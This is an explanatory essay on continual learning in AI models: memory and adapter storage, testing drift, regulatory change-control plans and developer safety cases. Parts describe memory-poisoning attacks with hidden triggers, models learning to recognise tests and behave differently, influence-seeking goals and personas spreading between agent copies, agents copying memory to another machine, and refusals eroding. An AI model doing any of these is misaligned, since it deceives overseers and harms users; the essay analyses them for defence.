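People at Anthropic expected continual learning to be solved soon. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer noted that these remarks left outsiders wondering whether Anthropic knew something they didn't.

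### Whether long contexts and saved notes are enough

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Patel describes and rejects the argument that a model with a long enough window might learn a job simply by keeping its whole working history there. According to this argument, people often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps a model only needs a window that can hold six months of experience.

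Six months of an employee's emails, documents and meetings could fit in a context window two and a half times as long as that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. If the employee's material comes to half a novel a day, six months, or about 125 working days, would produce about 63 novels, or 5 million tokens.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that saved notes, small additions to the weights and occasional retraining can already teach a model people's preferences, though he accepts that they don't allow radical changes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further and thinks ordinary scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special breakthrough.

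Patel has two main objections. The stored context grows with everything the model reads, so it can't keep growing across millions of users. Models also tend to perform worse when the context is very long. Amodei told him that this drop in performance can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

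Patel has also compared relying on written notes to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until the first mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No number of notes would produce a good player. The analogy is fair for some skills, but an AI model, unlike the new student, already has a wide range of abilities. Many of its failures at work come from not knowing how a particular firm does things, which a note can explain.

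The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of a job is facts and preferences and how much is skill. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers an extreme case, far from most office jobs, in which a system invents new fields of knowledge and then builds further fields on them. He doubts that language models can do this at all, and he thinks that centuries of new ideas could never work as text in a context window.

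### What developers had released by late 2026

No frontier developer is publicly known to have released a general-purpose model whose weights update immediately from each user's interactions. Meta has come closest to describing one. It released Muse Wonder on 12 October, and *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes an "Active Memory" that carries what matters to a user from one conversation to the next. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, told Griffin that the model can carry information across "days, weeks, months" (*Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, 2026). The announcement doesn't explain how Meta stores this information. Saved notes would be enough, so the feature isn't evidence that the weights change.

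Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records that, as of November, Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had released Hydrogen and Neon. None of these models is known to update its weights during use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that Sutskever's company might be about to show its first product, but there was no news of a release in the autumn. Douglas's prediction for 2026 therefore looked doubtful near the end of the year, although a company could have made progress without announcing it.

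A university group got a model to change its own weights. Fan, Liu and nine co-authors reported the result in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), which appeared on 16 November. According to the Rio Times article *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights a copy of those weights, some graded answers to maths problems and a programming workspace. The model could edit the weights directly and test the result up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing the edit. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

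The experiment falls well short of continual learning. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The model submitted only three edits in eight sessions, and one of them made no statistically significant difference. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The lessons came from marked maths problems, not from users. Even so, the paper recommends that a person approve every model made this way.

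### Three places to store a lesson

Suppose a furniture shop corrects its AI assistant: "We date our invoices from the day of delivery, not the day of the order." That lesson is right for this shop but would be wrong for many others. Now suppose a fraudster teaches the assistant that one of the shop's suppliers has a new bank account. How much harm this false lesson does, and how much work it takes to remove, depend on where the system stores what it learns.

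**Weights shared by all users.** Self-distillation is one way to turn a written correction into a change in the weights. It uses the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the question together with the correction, while the student sees only the question. The student answers, and training makes its probabilities more like the teacher's, so that it learns to behave as if it had read the correction. Training reduces the gap between them, which is

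KL = Σ *s*(*y*) × ln(*s*(*y*) / *t*(*y*)),

where *s*(*y*) and *t*(*y*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give answer *y*, and Σ means adding up over all the answers. Say there are only two answers, and the student picks the delivery date 20% of the time and the teacher 90%. The gap is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36. Once training has raised the student's figure to 80%, the gap is only 0.04.

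In his talk *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, Hübotter (2026) claimed that self-distillation enables continual learning from arbitrary data. He pointed to a coding tool that updates its model's weights and had over 3,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though stars measure interest rather than performance. But in tests on five open models that reason at length before answering, using the method to train a student model towards a better-informed teacher cut accuracy on competition maths by up to 17% in relative terms. The loss was larger when the student lacked more of the teacher's information.

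If all users share the same weights, the shop's invoice rule reaches every other business, and so does the fraudster's bank account. Such a lesson is also very hard to find by inspecting the weights. MIT researchers reported in November that GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a small model's weights that the model played the video game Pong, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. But the models in their tests were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who took no part in the work, said a comprehensive understanding of frontier models remains a long way off.

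Deleting a single lesson from shared weights is no easier. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that train a model to stop producing certain material, but these methods may only hide it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models after applying unlearning methods that also try to preserve general abilities. On average, the models still retained 21% of the material they were meant to forget. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, because the rounding erased the small changes that had hidden the material.

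**A small set of weights for each user or organisation.** Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the low-rank training described earlier, and its small addition to the fixed model is an adapter. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers. LoRA replaces a table *W* with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With *B* only eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the two together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. It works well for small changes, but nobody could turn a cookbook into a motorcycle manual that way.

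Businesses can already buy batched updates made for a single customer. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* describes a service in which a company records its AI agents' work, selects examples and trains an open model on them, either by changing all the weights or by adding an adapter. The founders of Engram, a start-up, want to go further. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they describe putting a team's knowledge into the weights and imagine everyone having their own model that is "always training". Sequoia's page is an investor's publicity, so it is better evidence of Engram's aims than of what works.

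With a separate adapter, the invoice rule and the false bank account both stay in the shop, although every employee who uses the assistant may receive the false account. Nobody can read the adapter, but the shop can ask the model the same questions with and without it and compare the answers. Removing the adapter restores the original model immediately, but it also deletes the invoice rule. To delete only the false account, the shop has to train a new adapter on all its examples except the bad ones, so it needs to have kept its training examples.

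**Written memory.** The assistant can also save "Invoices: use delivery date" as a note, just as a chatbot notes that a user is vegan. Programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keep such instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. Anyone can open the file, find the false bank account and delete the line. But if the agent has already copied the account number into a payment template, deleting the line doesn't change the template.

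Some memories are stored outside the main model, but not as text. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module whose weights change in real time in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. A developer can restrict who shares such a module, but can't read its contents to check them.

| Where the lesson is | Who gets a poisoned lesson | Can people read it? | Can people delete it? |
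|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Everyone who uses the model | Hardly at all in a large model | Only by going back to an earlier checkpoint, or retraining |
| An adapter | One user or organisation | No, but they can compare answers with and without it | The whole adapter, yes; one lesson only by retraining |
| Written memory | Everyone whose agent reads it | Yes | Yes, but copies and later notes may remain |

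### Poisoning an agent's memory

Written memory is the easiest to inspect, but it is also easy to poison. Before each task, an agent with a large memory searches for the few records most similar to the task and reads only those, so one false record can influence it even if all the others are true. If the memory has 100,000 records and the agent reads the five closest to "pay the timber supplier", a single false record about paying the timber supplier will probably be among them. Batched training has the same weakness on subjects that only the attacker rates, but a false record in memory takes effect as soon as the agent retrieves it, without any training.

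In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen and colleagues planted false records in the memories of three kinds of agent, one that drove simulated cars, one that answered questions and one that handled health records. They designed each record so that the agent would retrieve it when a request contained a certain trigger. The attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, although fewer than one record in 1,000 was poisoned. Performance on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%, so tests without the trigger would have revealed very little.

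That attacker could write to the memory directly, which most users can't do. Dong and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker without that access. He used the agent like anyone else, but worded his requests so that the agent itself saved misleading records, which it later retrieved for another user. This attack requires a memory that several users share. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker mostly corrupts his own, unless he can get the victim's agent to read a web page or email that he wrote.

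These experiments show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against a commercial product with its own filters. They do suggest putting filters at the point where an agent saves information. The agent could save a harmless preference by itself but need a person's approval before it saves anything that affects payments or passwords. Each record should also show which user, web page or document it came from, so that if the shop discovers the fraud, it can find everything else from the same source.

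### Tests of a model that has changed

Two publications from 2026 detail which safeguards continual learning would weaken: the analysis by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series on the forum LessWrong. Both rely on hypothetical cases and other people's research, and neither measures how a continually learning product behaves.

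The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that couldn't help much with attacks on software when experts tested it. After release, it works with honest security researchers, who often discuss such attacks. Six months later it knows far more about them, although nobody meant to teach it anything dangerous and nobody has tested it again. If it then causes harm, investigators will struggle to tell whether the cause was its original training, something it learned later or both.

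A model that learns from everything will also learn from its tests, so constant testing could teach it to recognise them and behave more carefully when it does. A developer can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and then deleting it. But if the original has kept learning, the result will be out of date by the time it arrives, so the developer has to decide how much change makes a new test necessary.

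If researchers knew which parts of a model produce refusals, they could also check those parts after every update instead of asking the model thousands of dangerous questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks this might reveal damage before it shows in the model's answers. But the Initiative admits that today's methods describe a model at one moment, and that nobody has mature tools for tracking its parts through continual learning.

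Memory makes test results go out of date even if the weights never change. Developers usually test a model with an empty or invented memory, while users' agents have months of notes. Suppose the notes of one user in 1,000 would lead the agent to do something dangerous. A million test prompts with an empty memory would not reveal this. The developer would have to test about 3,000 different users' memories to have a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the behavior.

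Inventing realistic memories is difficult. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a real memory contains long chains of cause and effect, in which an agent tries something in May, draws a conclusion in June and relies on it in September. Copying real users' memories would solve that problem but raise privacy problems. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will still be good enough if the memory is written text and can change the agent only by a limited amount.

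It also predicts that companies will keep the most freely learning models inside their own laboratories and release tested snapshots to the public. Each snapshot would be another batched update, based on the company's own work instead of users' feedback. This arrangement would protect the public from untested changes, but not the company's staff and systems. Developers of open models might not be as careful.

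### Lessons that arrive one at a time

A model that learns live updates on each example as it arrives, so nobody can search the full set for patterns first, as they can with a batch. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with current fine-tuning services, where customers submit all their examples together and the company can filter the complete set. With a live model, an attacker can spread the same examples over weeks, and each may look harmless on its own.

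For instance, a fraudster might first teach the shop's assistant that the timber supplier has moved, then that the supplier has a new bookkeeper, and finally that the bookkeeper has sent new bank details. Any one of these could be true, but a person who saw them all together, from an email address nobody at the shop recognised, would phone to check. An automatic filter could do something similar if it compared each new lesson with everything in the memory before saving it, but the first steps would still look innocent when they arrived.

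Filtering training data before release would also become much less useful. Some developers remove dangerous material, such as details about biological weapons, from the text on which they train a model. A current model can still find some of this material online, but it can only combine what fits into its context. A model that keeps learning could read a little every day and retain it. The developer could switch learning off for conversations about such subjects, but then the model would also learn nothing from the doctors and biologists who have good reasons to discuss them.

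Written memory again has an advantage over weight updates, because a filter can check what the agent saved as well as what it read. If an agent reads 500 pages and saves two paragraphs, a person can review those two paragraphs. When an agent learns by updating its weights, the filter can check only the input.

### Lessons that spread between copies

If two hundred agents work for the same company, they can share a memory so that they don't each have to discover that the printer needs a special driver. But the shared memory will also spread one agent's mistake to all the others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this memetic spread and gives a small-scale present-day example, in which several Claude Code agents working on one task read the same CLAUDE.md file.

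Separate memories slow the spread but don't necessarily stop it, because agents also read one another's work. Suppose that an agent with a false lesson passes it to an average of *R* others before somebody corrects it. After *n* rounds, one false lesson produces about

*Rⁿ*

new cases in that round. If *R* is 1.5, there are about 58 new cases in the tenth round. If *R* is 0.8, there are about 0.1, so the lesson has most likely died out. Human reviewers therefore don't have to find every false lesson. They have to find them soon enough, or limit sharing enough, to keep *R* below 1. The formula ignores the fact that agents eventually run out of others to infect, and nobody has measured *R* for a commercial system.

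The post's larger concern is goals. A model that has to be both helpful and harmless sometimes can't be both, and may work out a general rule about which comes first. Until recently, that rule was lost when the conversation ended. If the model saves it, the rule affects later tasks, and in a shared memory it affects other agents as well. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher whom the post cites, adds that any goal of gaining influence has an unusual advantage here, because it gives an agent a reason to pass the goal on to future copies.

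There is weak evidence that something like this can happen. The post cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot "personas" that persuaded users to share the prompts that produced them, so that other people would start the same persona in their own chats. Humans had to carry the text between chats, but agents with a shared memory wouldn't need them to. These cases come from people who got caught up in strange conversations, though, and they don't show that an agent doing a company's accounts would develop any such goal.

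Written memory is riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent could copy a few small text files to another computer and start a new agent with the same instructions and experience. It wouldn't have to steal the model's weights, which are far larger and usually better protected. The post still treats a shared memory that people can't read as the greater danger.

### Refusals that wear away

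The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that no barrier in the weights protects a model's refusals from later learning, so honest objections, like those of the security professional in the earlier example, could weaken them. A small calculation shows why more feedback from the same users wouldn't help.

Suppose that 98 of every 100 people who object to a refusal are honest security professionals and two are criminals. All 100 are satisfied if the model then complies, so each gives a reward of 1, and the average reward for complying is also 1. The criminals' satisfaction looks the same as everyone else's. If the developer could identify the two harmful cases and give each a reward of −100, the average would be

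0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02,

and the model would learn to keep refusing. But the harm happens somewhere else, perhaps months later, to people who never used the model. Their losses don't appear in the feedback.

Experiments confirm that harmless training can weaken refusals, though most have tested only a single round. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open assistant, on a harmless collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The damage wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Developers can mix examples of proper refusals into each round, and the LessWrong post suggests that a model that learns in use could get a little of this training every day.

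*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) comes closer to repeated learning on the job. It describes a coding agent that built up a written memory of its past work. The agent refused nearly all of a set of harmful coding requests at first, but only a little over half with the memory, even though its weights hadn't changed. A developer who keeps the weights fixed and adds a memory can't assume that the model will still refuse such requests, and should test it with the memory in place.

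The job itself may also reward bad behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats work after release as a further stage of training, in which the model learns to do well at whatever task the customer sets. Salespeople can become more manipulative over the years, and lawyers who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. A model that learns from sales figures might also become more manipulative. The post mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Such training serves the customer but also gives the model practice in deception.

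### Faster repair

Continual learning would also let developers and users correct faults sooner. In the earlier example, 7,000 people got a wrong dosage before the next update. If the model could learn the right dosage the day after a nurse first reported the error, that number would fall to a few hundred at most. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects the same to apply to a model's conduct. If an agent behaved badly in an unforeseen situation, the developer could train it on that situation at once, which might last better than adding a line to its standing instructions. But the post warns that a method that teaches new skills well won't necessarily teach good conduct well.

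Corrections could also apply only to the customer who made them. The furniture shop's invoice rule is useful to the shop but would be a nuisance anywhere else, so it never needed to enter the shared weights. Storing it in an adapter or a note lets the shop benefit immediately, without exposing anyone else to the shop's mistakes. This addresses many of the complaints about forgetful assistants.

A readable memory also helps investigators. They can see what an agent had saved before it made a bad payment, and an agent that still has a record of its actions can explain them better than one that has lost its earlier reasoning. The record is reliable only if the agent keeps it honestly, so the shop should also keep logs that the agent can't edit.

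The developer can correct the wrong dosage quickly without live learning. A false correction from an attacker would reach patients as fast as a true one from a nurse, unless somebody checked it first. A pharmacist can check it in a few minutes. The developer can then put the approved dosage in a written note that every copy of the model reads, and train it into the weights at the next batched update.

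## Limits on change agreed in advance

Cursor's five-hour loop could produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year. If an outside reviewer needed a week for each one, a year's updates would take 34 years to review. Without outside review, though, the developer is the only judge of its own work. A middle course is for the developer to state beforehand what updates may change, how it will test them and what would require a new review, and for someone else to approve this plan once. Updates that keep to the plan need no further permission.

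### Change plans for medical software

The most developed version of this approach comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, including software that reads scans. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and don't change with use, from adaptive ones, which keep learning. The AI devices it had authorised by then were typically locked, and a manufacturer who retrained one might have to apply for authorisation again. The distinction isn't sharp, because a manufacturer can retrain a locked algorithm every month, and these batched updates can change the device as much as live learning does.

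The FDA now lets manufacturers apply for future changes together with the device itself, in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. The first part describes the planned modification. For software that looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs from one type of camera, the modification might be retraining it for a second camera.

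The second part, the protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It might require the new version to find at least 90% of the damaged eyes in 1,000 photographs graded by specialists, and to flag no more than 10% of the healthy ones.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the change. Retraining for the new camera could make the software worse with the old one, so the protocol should include tests on both.

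This may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The guidance also discusses changes that still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). If the eye software started to diagnose glaucoma as well, for instance, it would have a new medical purpose that the plan couldn't cover.

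In February 2020, the FDA authorised a device with a predetermined change control plan, before it had any guidance on such plans. The device, Caption Guidance, helps a nurse move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA's rule for devices of this type requires a protocol that states how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and how the manufacturer will test changes the protocol covers. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024).

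A chatbot's developer would find it much harder to write a protocol than Caption Guidance's developer did, because it would have to cover thousands of tasks, many without an agreed right answer. Caption Guidance has only one task, and heart specialists can judge whether an image is usable.

### Systems that keep learning under EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar idea for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn after release must eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. Suppose a recruitment system ranks graduates of one university too highly. Employers mostly interview the people at the top of the list and hire some of them, and training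 on these hires reinforces the system's bias. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The recruitment company could therefore document monthly retraining, with limits on any loss of accuracy, and would not need a new assessment while it stayed within those limits. However, providers of recruitment software carry out the assessment themselves, so the plan doesn't need outside approval like the FDA's for a medical device.

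No provider has to comply with either article yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Neither article applies to a general-purpose model as such, though both would apply to a recruitment system built on one. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting the model. If a model poses systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the company's released models that pose systemic risk and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. The Act gives general-purpose models no exemption like the one in Article 43.

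Under the law, whether a model needs stricter rules depends partly on the computing power used to train it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that this measure would become less reliable if models gained abilities after release. Regulators might then turn to how developers let their models change, which a change plan sets out.

He also asks who should be liable if an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches a model to discriminate. It could be the agent, the software company that adapted the model, or the original developer. A change plan wouldn't settle this, but it could record which of them had agreed to test for discrimination.

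### What a plan could measure

A plan for a model that learns continually needs a limit on how far the model may move from the version that passed the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which set a maximum distance from that version and automatically start new tests if the model exceeds it. It also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from those that must stay stable. As of January 2026, it did not describe any of these ideas as fully developed.

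To limit drift, the developer first needs a way to measure how far the model has moved. The size of the change in the weights is a poor measure, because a small change to some weights can matter more than a large change to others. The KL measure from the previous section compares the probabilities that two models give to each answer, and developers already use it in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its starting point. But averaging it over all requests can hide a dangerous change in a few of them.

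Suppose a bank's chatbot used to open half its answers with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and now uses "Hello" 90% of the time. The gap is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The chatbot also used to refuse 99% of requests for another customer's balance, and now refuses 1%. The gap on those requests is about 4.5, but if only one request in 10,000 is of this kind, that gap adds 0.00045 to the average. The harmless change of greeting adds about 800 times as much. The developer therefore needs a separate limit for each dangerous kind of request, but can't set one for a danger nobody has thought of.

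Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed in 2026 to forecast drift as well as measure it. A developer would run a copy of the system through long series of simulated interactions and train a second model to predict how its behaviour would change. If the predictions began to fail, a circuit breaker would pause learning or undo it. They warn that small differences in what a system experiences could lead to very different behaviour, which would make forecasts unreliable.

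Logs record what the model read, but that can reveal little about what it learned, as the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments show. A developer could test its logs by secretly planting ten false lessons and asking investigators to trace the resulting wrong answers back to them. If the investigators identify the right lessons, retraining without those lessons should make the wrong answers disappear.

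Separating fixed parts from learning parts is simple if the model learns through notes or an adapter, but much harder within one set of weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment* (2024), Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of the weights in open chat models were critical to their refusals. Further training could break the refusals even when the researchers restricted how those weights could change. Even freezing every weight isn't enough to preserve refusals, since the coding agent in the previous section refused far fewer harmful requests once it had a memory.

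Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had a language model turn lessons from rewards into instructions that people can read. The model's weights stay fixed, but the method performs worse than reinforcement learning that changes them.

Before each redeployment, a developer could also repeat the training that gives an assistant its intended character, such as being honest and refusing dangerous requests. There is some evidence that this works in the short term. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples restored good behaviour in a model that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. But good answers afterwards don't prove that the fault has gone, as Sanderson and colleagues showed with dormant backdoors. To check, the developer could train a copy of the repaired model on a small amount of the original bad data and see whether it goes wrong sooner than a model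 that never had the fault.

### Safety cases for training runs

A developer can also agree on conditions for the training itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, the developer would also have to explain in the safety case why those requests resemble real ones and what would limit the harm if the model failed to refuse.

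OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities bring behaviour that is hard to foresee, and it doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

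*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines outside the company's own post. Under the guidelines, a colleague writes a dissent identifying holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI must carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

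Some of these rules resemble ones OpenAI already had. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) reported that staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That boundary would be hard to apply to a loop like Cursor's, where customers' use of the released model supplies the training data. By November, OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and mandatory safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

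thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that four outside organisations signed agreements in November to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

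thezvi was also sceptical of the September guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he wrote that following all of them still wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they rely on lists of risks, which can leave out the risk that matters. He also wants attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed capability thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify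 OpenAI's own scores. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

### A sample plan for a customer-service model

A parcel company uses a model to answer questions about deliveries and to grant small refunds. The model handles 200,000 conversations a month, and the company retrains it monthly on customers' feedback. Ordinary customer service isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the plan would be voluntary. The company's risk officer, who doesn't work for the team that trains the model, approves it once a year:

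| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Tone, wording, the order of questions, and explanations of delivery rules that staff have approved |
| Changes that need a new review | A different base model, new tools, new sources of feedback, new rewards or higher refund limits |
| Accuracy test | On 2,000 routine questions, at most 2 percentage points below the approved baseline, with 95% confidence |
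| Privacy test | No disclosures in 5,500 attempts to obtain another customer's details |
| Maximum drift | A different decision from the baseline in at most 3% of all test cases and 1% of refund cases |
| Stop conditions | One confirmed disclosure of a customer's details; refunds 20% above the comparison group over a week; a serious alert that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes |

Suppose that, on a 2,000-question test, a candidate gets 70 questions wrong that the baseline got right, and 50 right that the baseline got wrong. Its score is then one point lower. The margin of error is about 1.645 × √(70 + 50) / 2,000, or 0.9 points, so the true loss is probably no more than 1.9 points and the candidate just passes. Because the baseline stays fixed, a later candidate that lost another point would fail.

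In a single privacy test, 3,000 attempts without a leak would rule out a leak rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the company tests a new candidate every month. If all twelve leaked at that rate, the chance that at least one passed during the year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 5,500 attempts per candidate, that chance would be about 5%.

The drift limit applies only to decisions, such as whether to grant a refund or pass the customer to a person, so changes to the model's greeting don't count. Before setting the limit, the company should run the baseline twice on the same cases. If the two runs differ on 0.6% of refund cases, a limit of 1% leaves little room for real improvement. When a candidate exceeds the limit, a person reads the changed decisions, because some may be corrections.

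A new version that passes goes first to 5% of customers, or about 333 conversations a day. If 4% of conversations normally end in a refund, that is about 13 refunds a day. The daily number would be at least 20% higher by chance about one day in four, so staff would soon learn to ignore a daily alarm. A weekly total at least 20% above normal would occur by chance only about once in 30 weeks. A disclosure of someone's address, however, should stop the release at once. After either a weekly excess or a disclosure, the company restores the previous checkpoint while it investigates.

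The training team will be tempted to loosen a threshold when a candidate narrowly fails, so only the risk officer should be able to change the plan, and never for a candidate that the parcel company has already tested. The plan will also miss some faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests before partly restoring it. The parcel company should likewise let any employee stop a release over a fault the plan doesn't mention, and add a test for that fault before the next update.
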